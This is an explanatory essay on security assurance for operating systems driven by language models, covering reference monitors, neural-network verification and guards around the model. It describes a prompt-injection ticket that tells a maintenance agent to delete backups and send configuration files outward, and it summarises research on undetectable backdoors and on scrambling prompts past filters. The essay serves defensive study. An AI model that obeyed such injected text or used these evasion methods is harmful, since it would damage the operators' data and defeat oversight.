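# Can an operating system driven by a language model be assured for security?

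## Language-model-driven operating systems and what assurance means

In a language-model-driven operating system, the outputs of a language model determine what happens to files, processes, network connections and other machine resources. A language model is a program that has learned, from large amounts of text, to predict the next piece of text. Ordinary software can act on the text it produces, for example by deleting a file or starting a program that the text names. Operating systems have traditionally made such decisions with fixed code that engineers could read. Security assurance means giving justified reasons to believe that a system will never, or only very rarely, do certain harmful things. People have worked on assurance for conventional operating systems for more than fifty years, and much of what they learned still applies when a model makes the decisions.

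### What an operating system does

An operating system sits between programs and hardware. Its central part, the kernel, divides the processor's time among running programs (processes), allocates memory, organises stored data as files and operates devices such as disks and network cards. Programs use the hardware only through a fixed set of requests, called system calls, such as those to open a file or start a process. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the operating system's role to three functions: sharing resources among concurrent activities, mediating every access to those resources through an interface it controls, and keeping state that outlasts one session and shapes the next.

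Mediation needs rules about who may do what, called privileges. *Engineering Trustworthy Secure Systems* (2022), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines privileges as the behaviours and outcomes that a system allows or forbids a subject (anything active, such as a running program). Privileges are usually shown as a table. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, the table has one row per subject and one column per object (a file, a device, another program), and each cell lists the permitted operations, such as read, write or execute.

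Processors help enforce the table in hardware. An ordinary program runs in a restricted mode, while the kernel runs in an unrestricted mode, called "ring 0" on many processors. From here on, "privileged action" means any action that uses authority over machine resources, such as deleting a file, starting a process, or sending data out.

### Three ways a learned component gets this power

A learned component is a part whose behaviour comes from training rather than written rules. The most modest way to give one power over a machine is to put a small learned policy inside the kernel to make decisions that engineers would otherwise handle with a rule of thumb, such as which process runs next, which data to keep in fast memory, or how quickly to send packets. *LDOS*, an article on the blog of ACM SIGOPS, a professional society for operating-systems researchers, describes such a project at four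 US universities.

The LDOS team argues that the hand-written rules in operating systems are outdated. Linux schedules processes with an algorithm that dates from 1995, and its default rule for network congestion is about twenty years old. Researchers have found the kernel leaving processor cores idle while tasks were ready to run. On a consumer robot, a navigation program that works well alone can fail catastrophically when an object-detection program runs beside it, because the operating system misses the deadlines that navigation depends on. A policy that learns from the workload might do better. But the team acknowledges that a bad decision on the kernel's fast path can be catastrophic and hard to detect, whereas a chatbot's user can often spot a bad answer. The team therefore also works on verification and on monitors that watch the policy as it runs.

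These policies are mostly not language models, although the same team has begun to use language models to write policy code. They are relevant because they have the narrowest outputs of any learned component with this kind of power. A scheduler only picks one process from a list, so a bad choice can starve the navigation program of processor time but cannot by itself send out the payroll.

*LLM as OS, Agents as Apps* (Ge, Ren and colleagues, 2023) made the much bolder proposal that the language model itself should be the operating system. It likened the model to the kernel, its context window (the text it can take into account at once) to memory, external storage to files, and tools to devices and programming libraries. Programs would become "agents", systems in which a model plans a task and carries it out step by step with tools.

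A year later, an overlapping group built a system that gave the model a different role. In Mei, Zhu and colleagues' *AIOS* (2024), the kernel is conventional software, and the language model is a "core", like a processor core, that runs when the scheduler gives it work. The kernel breaks an agent's request into calls such as "generate text", "read memory" or "run tool", puts each call in a queue, and serves the queues either in order of arrival or in turns. One module saves a half-finished piece of model output so that another agent can use the model. An access manager checks an agent's rights before an operation runs. To use hardware, the AIOS kernel relies on the ordinary operating system beneath it. The headline result is up to 2.1 times faster execution, which has no bearing on security.

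*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (Lin, Pao and colleagues, 2026) surveys this literature and finds that its metaphors for the model, such as kernel and processor, openly conflict. It proposes splitting every such system into a probabilistic part, where the model generates, and a deterministic part, which controls what happens. The choice of metaphor determines what has to be trustworthy. Every security claim rests on the model's outputs if the model is the kernel, but if it is a processor, other software can refuse what it produces.

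The proposals of 2026 mostly take the latter course. In *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)*, Sharma and Shah (2026) treat the model as untrusted and its outputs as proposals. A separate policy layer authorises or denies each proposal, denying by default where the rules are ambiguous, and an execution layer carries out those that are authorised. Sharma and Shah concede that some policy questions, such as whether a document is sensitive, may need a learned classifier, in which case only the system's response to the classifier's output is deterministic. This is a real weakness, because a policy layer that acts deterministically on a wrong label will allow the wrong action every time.

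*AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at the Chinese company Tencent, starts from a mismatch between users, who authorise tasks, and operating systems, which grant access to resources. Someone who asks an agent to organise a project's results and write a summary has in practice often given it general powers to read files, use the network and start other programs. In the *AgenticOS* design, the agent must submit a structured manifest before it starts, declaring the inputs, outputs, network domains and tools that the task needs. The system then builds an environment that contains only those, so an agent whose manifest lists no network access has no way to make a network call. The paper rightly assumes that an attacker may control the agent process completely. It also assumes a small, verifiable kernel and a trusted source for the manifests, so the design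 still depends on the manifests being correct. A third proposal, *AgentKernel* (2026), criticises existing agent products for connecting a model to powerful tools without an operating system designed to mediate between them from end to end.

In the third case, Li and colleagues argue that an agent on an ordinary machine is already an operating system, so the problem arises without anyone building a new one. The harness, which is the conventional software around the model, combines the user's request, the contents of files, web pages and the results of earlier steps into a single input. The model produces text that names an action, and the harness runs it, by default with the full authority of the user who started the agent. Today's coding agents meet all three criteria above, while a plain chatbot meets none and a tool-using model without memory meets only the one about mediated access.

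Such agents lack the protection that normally comes with the role. Li and colleagues looked in agents for counterparts to 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks, and found 11 present with essentially the same meaning and 65 missing. They based most of these judgements on documentation and design, not experiments, so the exact counts deserve less weight than the pattern. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) independently reached a similar view in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*. They treat the agent's runtime as the kernel and the model as an untrusted user, which is nearly the opposite of the 2023 picture.

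The reason for this distrust is prompt injection, in which a model follows text in a document, web page or tool result as if it were an instruction from its user. The model receives the request and the document as text through the same channel and cannot reliably tell them apart. Li and colleagues equate this with the much older "confused deputy" problem, in which an outsider gets a program that holds someone else's authority to use it on the outsider's behalf. The outsider needs only a way to get text to the model, not a password or access to the machine.

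### Anderson's reference monitor

In 1972 the Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and some of them would write their own programs. Keeping strangers out was not enough, because a legitimate user might be dangerous. Anderson and his panel concluded that the defence had to be built into whatever controls the execution of programs. An agent that reads outsiders' text poses much the same problem, because whoever writes the text has some influence over what runs.

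The panel built its plan around the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every reference by any program to any data, program or device against a list of what that user's programs may do. Anderson attached three requirements:

1. It must be tamper-proof. If the programs it governs can alter it, its checks mean nothing.
2. It must always be invoked. If some programs run without the check, those programs have become part of the security mechanism and must meet the same standard.
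3. It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in all cases.

Anderson (1972) explained in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* that "small enough" means it must be possible to prove the mechanism correct.

His worked example was GCOS III, an operating system for Honeywell machines. The hardware confined each user's program to its own stretch of memory, which is a kind of reference monitor. But a program had to call the operating system to read or write a device, and most of the operating system ran with that check switched off. This broke the rule that the check must always run. Treating the operating system itself as the monitor would not have helped, because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse. It was also open to tampering, since several teams had already broken in.

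NIST's glossary defines the trusted computing base (TCB) as all the hardware, firmware and software protection mechanisms that together enforce a security policy. In practice, it is everything that must work correctly for the security claim to hold, and the smaller it is, the easier it is to check. If a language model decides whether a deletion is acceptable, and no later component can block the deletion, the model is part of the TCB. A model with billions of learned numbers is unlikely to be small enough to check, given that 200,000 instructions were too many.

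Anderson's three requirements also give a quick test for guards, meaning software outside the model that checks or limits what its outputs can do, and for things that people mistake for guards. The most common mistake is to treat an instruction in the model's own input, such as "stay in this directory", as a guard. Li and colleagues find that such an instruction fails all three requirements, because the model may not follow it, injected text arrives in the same input and can override it, and its effect depends on a neural network that nobody can inspect well enough to verify. They judge that a sandbox, which confines the whole agent to part of the machine, meets all three requirements, and that software that intercepts each tool call meets the first two and part of the third.

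A check outside the model can still be inadequate. A check in the tool that writes files does not stop writes made through the command line. A policy engine can also run in the same process as the agents it governs, with no boundary between them, as *AgentKernel* notes of one governance toolkit.

### What counts as assurance

NIST, adapting an international standard, defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" that a claim has been or will be achieved. Assurance therefore requires a stated claim, since nobody can assure a system in general, and grounds for confidence in that claim. NIST distinguishes trust, which is a belief that people may hold about anything, from trustworthiness, which somebody has to demonstrate with evidence.

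A year without a known incident does not assure that an agent is secure. Its defences may be good, nobody may have seriously attacked it, or an attack may have succeeded without anyone noticing. The record would look the same in all three cases. It gives some evidence of how the agent handles ordinary work, which one can quantify under the right conditions, but very little evidence of how the agent would withstand an attacker who has not yet tried. NIST notes that one can observe that a system is insecure, but no observation allows anyone to declare an arbitrary system secure.

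Anderson's panel had made the same point about deliberate attacks. The Air Force and others used "tiger teams", groups that tried to break into systems in order to test them. When a team succeeded, it had found a flaw. When a team failed, wrote Anderson, all one could state was that "the security state of the system is unknown", because the result depended so heavily on who was on the team. (In 1972 this was hypothetical, since no known team had failed.)

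Better grounds start with a specification, a statement of what a component must and must not do. Under the definition in NIST's guide, it must be complete, precise and verifiable. Verification means showing that the component meets its specification. Validation means showing that the component, or the specification itself, fits its purpose and setting. Suppose a clean-up routine is specified to delete only files in a folder called "scratch". An engineer who shows that no sequence of inputs makes it delete anything else has verified it. If staff keep their only copy of the accounts in "scratch", the verified routine will destroy the accounts, a problem that only validation would have caught. NIST regards both as necessary but, even together, insufficient, because the requirements may have errors and gaps that nobody has found.

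The strongest form of verification covers every state a system can reach. NIST describes the ideal secure system as one that starts in a secure state and never moves to an insecure one. To establish this, an engineer proves that the starting state is secure and that every step the system can take from a secure state leads to another secure state. It follows by induction that the system is secure after any number of steps. This approach is attractive for language-model-driven systems because the steps the system can take can exclude some that the model proposes. If a guard blocks all steps that lead out of the secure states, the proof can treat the model as a source of arbitrary requests and ignore how it was trained.

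### Why a language model makes this hard

Most security claims have the same logical form: for every input *x* that an adversary can bring about, the system's action *a*(*x*) is in the set *A*(*x*) of acceptable actions. A language model complicates both the range of inputs and the set of acceptable actions.

It is impossible to test a model on every input, partly because there are too many. If a model distinguishes 100,000 different tokens (the word fragments it reads), there are 10^5000 possible messages of 1,000 tokens, and tests can cover only a negligible fraction of them. This would be tolerable if bad inputs turned up at random, because inputs that were rare in testing would then also be rare in use. But an adversary searches for bad inputs deliberately. A model that handles all but one in a million ordinary messages correctly can still fail every time on the one message that somebody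 has spent a week constructing.

The set *A*(*x*) is in some ways worse. Anyone can write down what a correct result is for a routine that sorts a list. But for the request "free some disk space on this machine", the correct decision depends on which logs an auditor will want, whether last month's installer is still useful, and what the person who made the folder called "old_final_2" intended. Nobody can write that down for most requests, and if they could, they would use ordinary code instead of a model. Without *A*(*x*), there is no specification to verify a decision against.

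The usual fallback is to specify some actions that are never acceptable, whatever the request, instead of trying to specify the right action. How much security this provides depends on which claims can be stated as such prohibitions.

### A maintenance agent on 10,000 machines

A hypothetical company runs a maintenance agent on 10,000 machines. The agent takes 100 privileged actions a day on each machine, or a million a day in total. It frees disk space, installs updates and reads support tickets. Outsiders such as customers and suppliers write the tickets, and anyone can send one.

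In the ordinary case, a ticket reports that an upload fails because a disk is full. The harness passes the ticket to the model with a list of large files, the model proposes deleting some of them, and the harness deletes them. But the ticket might also say, in the tone of a helpful engineer, that the fault is known and the fix is to remove the backup folder and send the configuration files to a diagnostic address. If the model takes this as an instruction, the agent already has the authority to carry it out.

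At a million actions a day, an error rate of one harmful action in a million means one harmful action a day. A rate of one in a billion means one every 1,000 days, or a little under three years. These figures assume that failures are accidental and happen one at a time. But all 10,000 machines run the same model, so an attacker's ticket that works on one may well work on the rest, and the attacker can send it to all of them in an afternoon.

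The company might want assurance of three claims:

1. The agent never deletes a file outside a named directory.
2. The agent never sends confidential data out of the company.
3. The agent only takes actions that its operator would approve.

The claim about deletion is the easiest to state, because whether a deletion is allowed depends only on where the file is. A program can check that without knowing why the model proposed the deletion. The check can still fail. A link inside the directory can point to a file elsewhere, and a check on the "delete" tool misses files deleted by a shell command or by an installer the agent starts. But an engineer can list and block these routes, and the claim stays the same whatever the ticket contained.

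The same outgoing message may be harmless or a serious leak, depending on where its contents came from, so a guard has to know what the agent read earlier and track it through every summary and rewrite. Someone also has to mark which data are confidential and decide which destinations count as outside. Zhao and colleagues describe two threats that a guard inspecting messages one at a time would miss. In the first, an agent reads from an internal service, summarises the result through a model and writes a report, and leaks secrets although each step was legitimate. The second is covert channels, in which an attacker infers information from the timing or size of the agent's calls without needing to see the data.

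The company wants the agent's actions to have the operator's approval, but nobody has a specification for that approval, because it depends on judgements the operator has not made and, at a million actions a day, will not make. The nearest substitute is something like the manifest in AgenticOS, which the operator approves once and a program can then enforce. This lets the company check that the agent acts within its manifest, but an agent can do that and still delete the wrong logs. A person still has to validate the manifest by judging whether it matches what the operator would have wanted on each ticket.

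## What can be proved about the model's own decisions

The most direct assurance for the company with the maintenance agent would be a proof about the model itself, such as a proof that no ticket can make it propose deleting a file outside the named directory. Researchers prove statements of this form about neural networks, which include language models. So far, the networks have mostly been far smaller than a language model, and the properties far simpler than "the operator would approve".

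### How to verify a neural network

A neural network calculates in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them and passes each sum through a simple function. Much of the verification literature uses ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Training sets the weights, so nobody writes the calculation by hand. But the calculation is still a precise sequence of instructions, as Bollig (2026) points out in *Verification of Neural Networks*, and in principle the methods for proving things about programs apply to it.

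The engineer specifies an input region and an output property, and asks whether every input in the region gives an output with that property. For an image classifier, the region might be all images in which no pixel differs from a given photograph by more than a small amount, and the property might be that the label stays the same, which is known as local robustness. The region holds far too many images to test one at a time, so a verifier goes through the network layer by layer, computing bounds on each layer's outputs that hold for every image in the region.

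Take a network with two inputs, *a* and *b*, each between 0 and 1, and the output

*y* = ReLU(*a* − *b*) + ReLU(*b* − *a*).

Suppose the engineer wants to prove that *y* never exceeds 1. The simplest method tracks the smallest and largest value of each quantity:

1. *a* − *b* lies between −1 and 1, and so does *b* − *a*.
2. ReLU removes the negative part, so each of the two units lies between 0 and 1.
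3. Their sum *y* therefore lies between 0 and 2.

The bound of 2 is correct but too loose to prove the claim. The true value of *y* is the distance between *a* and *b*, which is at most 1. The method gave 2 because it treated the two units as independent and allowed both to equal 1 at once. This is impossible, because *a* would have to be larger than *b* and *b* larger than *a*.

Splitting the proof into two cases avoids the loss. If *a* is at least *b*, the second unit is 0 and *y* = *a* − *b*, which is at most 1. If *a* is less than *b*, the first unit is 0 and *y* = *b* − *a*, which is at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so the proof is complete.

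A linear bound can sometimes avoid the split. For any *z* between −1 and 1, ReLU(*z*) is at most (*z* + 1)/2. Replacing each unit with that line gives *y* ≤ (*a* − *b* + 1)/2 + (*b* − *a* + 1)/2 = 1, because *a* and *b* cancel. Leading verifiers carry linear expressions like this through the network instead of plain intervals. The line is still loose in the middle of the range (when *a* = *b*, the true output is 0 but the bound is still 1), and in a deep network the looseness builds up from layer to layer until the verifier has to split after all.

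### Why splitting can take forever

Each ReLU unit is either on and passes its sum along, or off and outputs zero. Once every unit's state is fixed, the network is linear and easy to analyse. But *n* units have 2^*n* combinations of states, and in the worst case a verifier has to check them all. For a network with 300 units, that is about 2 × 10^90 cases.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a solver that puts off the splitting. The solver first ignores the ReLU constraints and tries to solve only the linear part of the problem, as the same group explains in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017). This let it handle networks ten times larger than earlier methods could. The group also showed that the verification problem is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network on it, but a method that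 always quickly found one, or showed that none exists, could also be used to quickly solve a very large class of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

One of those problems, 3-SAT, shows where the difficulty comes from. The task is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "*p* or *q* or not *r*". A single ReLU unit can test this clause. With 1 for true and 0 for false, ReLU(*r* − *p* − *q*) equals 1 when the clause fails and 0 when it holds. The sum of one such unit per clause is the number of failed clauses, and a few more units can rule out inputs between 0 and 1. A verifier that can tell whether the sum ever reaches zero can therefore solve the 3-SAT problem. VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural-network verifiers, uses 100 networks built on this principle to test whether the tools give correct answers.

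### What the tools have verified

The field's standard test case is ACAS Xu, a prototype system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. It has 45 networks, each with five inputs describing the aircraft's situation, 300 ReLU units and five outputs, one per possible advisory. Early proofs took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. VNN-COMP still sets the same 186 questions, with a limit of 116 seconds each.

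*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the latest round, in which 13 tools competed. The main track had 3,373 questions about 467 networks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Two researchers built the runner-up, which settled 3,108, in two months with an AI coding tool.

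Nearly a third of the questions on which the 94% is based concern sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters (learned numbers). At the other extreme, 18 questions concern an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but some of them let only a single pixel vary. The size of the input region matters at least as much as the size of the network. Transformers, the family of networks that includes today's language models, are harder to verify because they multiply quantities that both depend on the input. The competition's vision transformers label about 60% of their test images correctly. They have two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, while language models have billions.

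The benchmark nearest to an operating system covers learned parts of databases and video streaming. One kind of network predicts where a record sits in a database, another how many rows a query will return, and a third which video quality a connection can carry. An engineer can write down the properties to be proved, such as that the prediction error stays below a limit, or that a larger input never gives a smaller output. The LDOS team wants to put modest learned policies like these in the kernel, and this sort of proof looks like a realistic goal for such policies. However, the original database index used a tree of small networks, which the verifiers could not handle, so the benchmark's designers trained one larger network to replace it, and the proofs are about that replacement.

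The sentence classifiers come closest to the maintenance agent's problem. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a small network classifies the embedding. The designers took sentences from two datasets, one of users asking whether they are talking to a machine and one of medical queries. They generated variants of each sentence with the same meaning and drew the smallest box containing the embeddings of all the variants. The verifier proves that the small network assigns the right label to every point in the box. The proof does not cover the language model that produced the embeddings. A paraphrase that nobody generated may also have an embedding outside the box, and an attacker would look for one that does.

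Verifier bugs and rounding also affect every result of this kind. The organisers counted one wrong or unsupported answer from the winner, 94 from the fourth-placed tool and 955 from a newcomer with a last-minute error. Relying on a verifier's answer adds the verifier to the trusted computing base, so the organisers eventually want each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check. Many verification algorithms also assume exact arithmetic, but deployed networks round their numbers, so an answer very close to the boundary can change with the software that runs the network.

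Memory also limits verification in practice. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) note that standard implementations keep all the weights and bounds on one graphics processor, and they adapt techniques from model training to spread the work over several. That should allow larger networks to be verified, but it does not reduce the number of cases.

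### Guarantees for language models

In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied attention heads, the components that determine which earlier words a language model draws on. They computed bounds for GPT-2 small, an early model with 124 million parameters, to test whether a head keeps the same main target when every number in the input's embedding shifts slightly. Earlier research had assigned two heads the same job, detecting a repeated name. For a very small shift, Zhang and colleagues certified that one head kept its target on all 60 test sentences, but certified the other on only 1.7% of them.

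This is impressive interpretability research, but the main problem for security is how small the shifts are. Even the larger shifts in these experiments are only 3 to 7% of the distance to the nearest single-token change. The certified region therefore contains no other text, whereas someone who writes a malicious ticket can change every word. The guarantees for the whole model are also weaker than proofs, because they depend on an error term that the method estimates from samples and then doubles as a safety margin. A search for counterexamples to the certificates found none in 450 trials.

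*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) works with real text and much larger models. It bounds the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to a fixed prompt. All possible answers form a tree that branches at every token, and the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities along its path. The tree is too large to explore fully, but the total probability of the harmful answers found in any part of it is a lower bound on the true probability of harm. The search steers towards harmful branches, and the bound holds however crude the steering is.

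The bound cannot establish that a model is safe, though, because it proves only that the model is at least this dangerous on this prompt. A proof of safety needs an upper limit on the danger, which must count the unexplored part of the tree as potentially harmful.

### Checking every decision in a small world

In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) proved exact statements about a language model's decisions. They made the environment small enough to test every case and did not analyze the model's internals.

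The tool needs a list of every state in an environment, the actions available in each, and the probability of each result. One program turns a state into a prompt, and another reads the action from the model's reply. The tool begins at the starting state, prompts the model for an action, adds every state that might follow, and repeats this for each new state until no more appear. The model's choice in every reachable state is then known, and a conventional program called a model checker computes the exact probability of ever reaching a bad state.

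The team tried five openly available models, all small enough to run on one ordinary computer, in three environments. In the first, a taxi must not run out of fuel. In the second, a walker on a frozen lake of 16 squares must not fall into a hole, but the ice is so slippery that only a third of moves go in the intended direction. In the third, a trader must not go bankrupt. For comparison, the team also checked policies that had learned each task by trial and error. The table gives the probability of failure.

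| Policy | Taxi runs out of fuel | Walker falls in | Trader goes bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0 | 0.98 | no result after 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3n | 1 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Trial-and-error policy | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |

Today's models would surely do better, so the failure rates matter less than the method. In the runs that finished, the models reached between 4 and 691 states. Waiting for their replies took up almost all the time, and one model took more than four hours to get through 17 states.

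Mistral got a perfect score on the lake for the property "does not fall in", but it failed at the task of reaching the goal. It reached only four squares, with ten possible transitions between them. Those are exactly the numbers for a walker who starts in the top row, tries to go up at every step, and slips left and right along the edge for ever.

The proofs also hold only under narrow conditions. Each decision must depend only on the current state, with no memory of earlier steps. The model must also give the same reply every time to the same prompt, which is achieved by fixing the random seed. Changing the wording of the prompt creates a new policy, and the check has to start again. For the maintenance agent, the state would include the text of the ticket, and there are far too many possible tickets to ask the model about each one.

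### Impossibility results and what they assume

Besides these practical difficulties, theorems limit what anyone can do efficiently. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an untrusted company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company can build in a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key get a loan approved by changing a few insignificant digits in the application.

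The result has two versions. In the first, the trainer can use digital signatures, the technique that lets software confirm who issued a message, to add a backdoor to any model. An inspector who can only query the original and altered models cannot feasibly find an input on which they differ. In the second, the inspector sees everything, including the weights and the training data, and still cannot tell whether the model has a backdoor. This stronger version covers only certain simple learning methods, including one that produces ReLU networks with a single hidden layer. Both versions assume, as is standard in cryptography, that certain problems are too hard to solve in practice.

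The stronger version implies that a verifier that is fast and never wrong cannot certify some perfectly robust networks. Suppose an honest trainer delivers a perfectly robust network, and a dishonest one delivers a network that looks identical but in which a tiny change to any input can flip the answer. The verifier cannot certify the dishonest network, because it is never wrong. It cannot certify the honest one either, because that would distinguish the two networks, which the theorem rules out.

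The results above assume a malicious trainer who controls the training process. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows how much this assumption matters by considering an attacker who can only add mislabelled training examples. If training on those examples is enough to teach the model the secret trigger, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the trigger too. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with the theory, with both attacker and defender succeeding when the trigger was learnable and failing when it was cryptographically hard. The defender does need representative examples of the trigger, and Kaneko acknowledges that an attacker can make these hard to get. A supplier does control the training process, so a company that buys its model has to trust the supplier in a way that inspection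 may not be able to replace.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball and colleagues, 2025) studies filters, which are separate programs that read a model's prompts or outputs and block harmful ones. Under cryptographic assumptions, the paper shows that filtering prompts and filtering outputs can both be computationally intractable when the filter has no access to the model's internals. For example, an attacker can scramble a prompt so that a powerful model has time to decode it but a fast filter that uses little computation does not.

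This is a problem for any plan to screen tickets for malicious text, but much less of one for a guard that checks file paths, because the guard does not need to read the ticket.

People also cite Rice's theorem, by which no program can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. The theorem does not apply to a language model on its own, because the model reads a limited number of tokens and does a limited amount of arithmetic on them, so someone with unlimited time could try every input. Bollig makes a similar distinction between simpler networks. Questions expressed in linear arithmetic about ReLU networks are decidable, but a basic question about networks that feed their own state back at every step is not.

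A model that runs in a loop with a shell and writable files can write and run any program, so the whole system is as general as a computer. If its memory could grow without limit, no single method could determine, for every such agent, whether it will ever delete a certain file. Real machines have finite memory, so the question is decidable in principle, but a one-terabyte disk has 2 to the power of 8 trillion possible states, too many to check one by one.

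A proof about one particular system is still possible. If the harness has no operation that can delete a file, the agent cannot delete one through it, whatever the model outputs.

### Hard in general, provable in particular

Proofs about neural networks can still be feasible despite these theorems, because NP-completeness describes the hardest cases, and an engineer can choose to build a network that is easier to verify.

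Often most units in a network never change state within the input region. If the bounds show that a unit's sum is always positive, the unit is always on and needs no split, so only the undecided units add to the exponent. One VNN-COMP benchmark uses a network rewritten to compute exactly the same function with more undecided units, which makes the same property harder to prove. The difficulty therefore depends partly on how a network is built, and training can reduce it.

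Making a model verifiable usually lowers its accuracy. Another benchmark in the competition uses image classifiers that their designer trained to be verifiable. For small changes to each pixel, the standard-width version gets 83.5% of images right, and the verifier can prove robustness for 66.0%. When the permitted change is four times larger, the figures fall to 57.2% and 35.5%. Across six such networks, the verifier ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 questions. But when it succeeds, the proof covers every permitted change to that image. This limits what Goldwasser and colleagues' dishonest trainer can do, because no backdoor that works through changes of that size can exist around a certified image.

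*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) applied the same approach to a language model the size of GPT-2, which had to choose the right closing quotation mark, single or double. Somani could not find a small, exactly correct mechanism in the trained model, and concluded that "we must build the object we can verify". He replaced operations that are awkward for solvers with simpler ones, and swapped part of the attention mechanism for a short, readable program. He then proved that the resulting mechanism, which has only three connections, chooses correctly on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list, and that small disturbances to its final internal values do not change the choice. The check took 67 seconds.

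The redesigned model kept most of its general ability to predict text, so a model can be made easier to verify without ruining it. But the task is tiny, and for the closely related task of choosing the right closing bracket, the exact mechanism needed all 144 of the model's attention heads. For the 1,280 listed prompts, the proof adds little to testing, since anyone can run the model on them. The proof does add the guarantee about disturbances, which testing can't fully cover because there are infinitely many.

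### The question nobody can write down

Suppose the company had a perfect verifier that could instantly check any property of its model written as a formula. The company could find out whether any ticket makes the model propose a deletion outside the named directory, but not whether the model takes only actions that the operator would approve, because nobody has a formula for that property.

Even a simple task can have an incomplete specification. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) checks small transformers whose workings translate into readable code. One task is to list values by how often they occur. The specification requires every value to appear and the counts never to increase, but it omits the order of tied values, so a program can pass the check and still give the wrong answer. If a specification for a task this simple can be incomplete, one for "free some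 disk space" has little chance of being complete.

Verification research mostly avoids defining the right answer by proving robustness, which means that the decision stays the same when the input changes slightly. Such a proof doesn't show that the decision is correct. If the model was wrong to delete the audit logs, the proof shows that it would make the same mistake on every slightly different ticket. For text, it is also not clear that robustness is desirable. A small change to the pixels of a photograph should not change a model's answer from cat to dog, but adding "not" to "delete the old backups" should reverse the decision. Someone would have to decide which changes of wording should matter, and that requires much the same judgement as defining the right answer.

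Another workaround is to have a second model stand in for the operator. Nazeri and colleagues take a similar approach, defining harm as whatever a chosen judge labels harmful, where the judge may be a trained classifier. The company could train a classifier on the operator's past approvals and verify the agent against it. Any proof would then be about the classifier's outputs. The company would still need to validate that these match the operator's decisions, and an attacker could aim for tickets on which the two differ.

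In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023), Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues think the lack of specifications is one reason why learned components are unlikely to reach the very high reliability that conventional software sometimes achieves. They propose statistical guarantees instead, which limit how often a component errs in use. But counting errors also requires a right answer to compare with, and they note that some error is irreducible when people disagree about the correct label. Two competent administrators may well disagree about last month's installer, and then there is no single correct decision for the model to match, however fast the verifier is.

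## What can be proved about the software around the model

Nobody knows how to prove that the maintenance agent's model will never propose deleting the payroll database. But if the company puts a guard between the model's outputs and the machine, it can prove that the agent will never delete the database, because the proof is about the guard rather than the model. This is the most encouraging result for assuring an operating system driven by a language model. The argument is short, but making its assumptions true takes most of the effort.

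### One proof for all possible outputs

Write *s* for the state of a machine, *a* for a requested action, and *next*(*s*, *a*) for the state after the action runs. The guard is a function *G*(*s*, *a*) that answers "permit" or "refuse". The property *I*(*s*) is that, up to state *s*, the agent has deleted no file outside a directory called "scratch". NIST's induction from a secure starting state then requires an engineer to prove two statements:

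1. *I* holds in the starting state.
2. For every state *s* and every action *a*, if *I*(*s*) holds and *G*(*s*, *a*) permits the action, then *I*(*next*(*s*, *a*)) holds.

At the start, the agent has deleted nothing outside "scratch" because it has not done anything yet. If the guard refuses every deletion outside "scratch", no action it permits can change that. An action it refuses leaves the machine as it was. Therefore, whatever the model outputs, the agent will have deleted nothing outside "scratch" after any number of steps.

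The model appears in neither statement, so the proof holds even if an attacker controls the model completely or the company replaces it. The proof also has no error rate that would add up to failures over a million actions a day.

The proof assumes that every action that can delete a file goes through the guard, which is Anderson's requirement that the check always runs. This is easy to get wrong, because an agent might add an entry to the machine's job scheduler, and a different process would then delete the files at midnight without going through the guard.

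It also assumes that the guard's code computes *G*. Suppose the guard looks up a path and finds that it lies inside "scratch". Before the deletion runs, another process replaces part of the path with a link to the accounts folder, so the system deletes a file that the guard never checked. One remedy is to check inside the kernel at the moment of deletion. Another is to use capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that name a resource and grant the right to use it. If the agent's process holds a token only for "scratch", it cannot refer to a file elsewhere, and the guard does not have to interpret a path.

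The last assumption is that the property rules out the harm the company wants to prevent. An agent could move the accounts into "scratch" and delete them there, or overwrite every file with zeros, without deleting anything outside "scratch". The company would lose its accounts even though the theorem was still true. The engineer can add rules against moving and overwriting, but nobody can tell from the proof whether another rule is missing.

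### A published version of the proof

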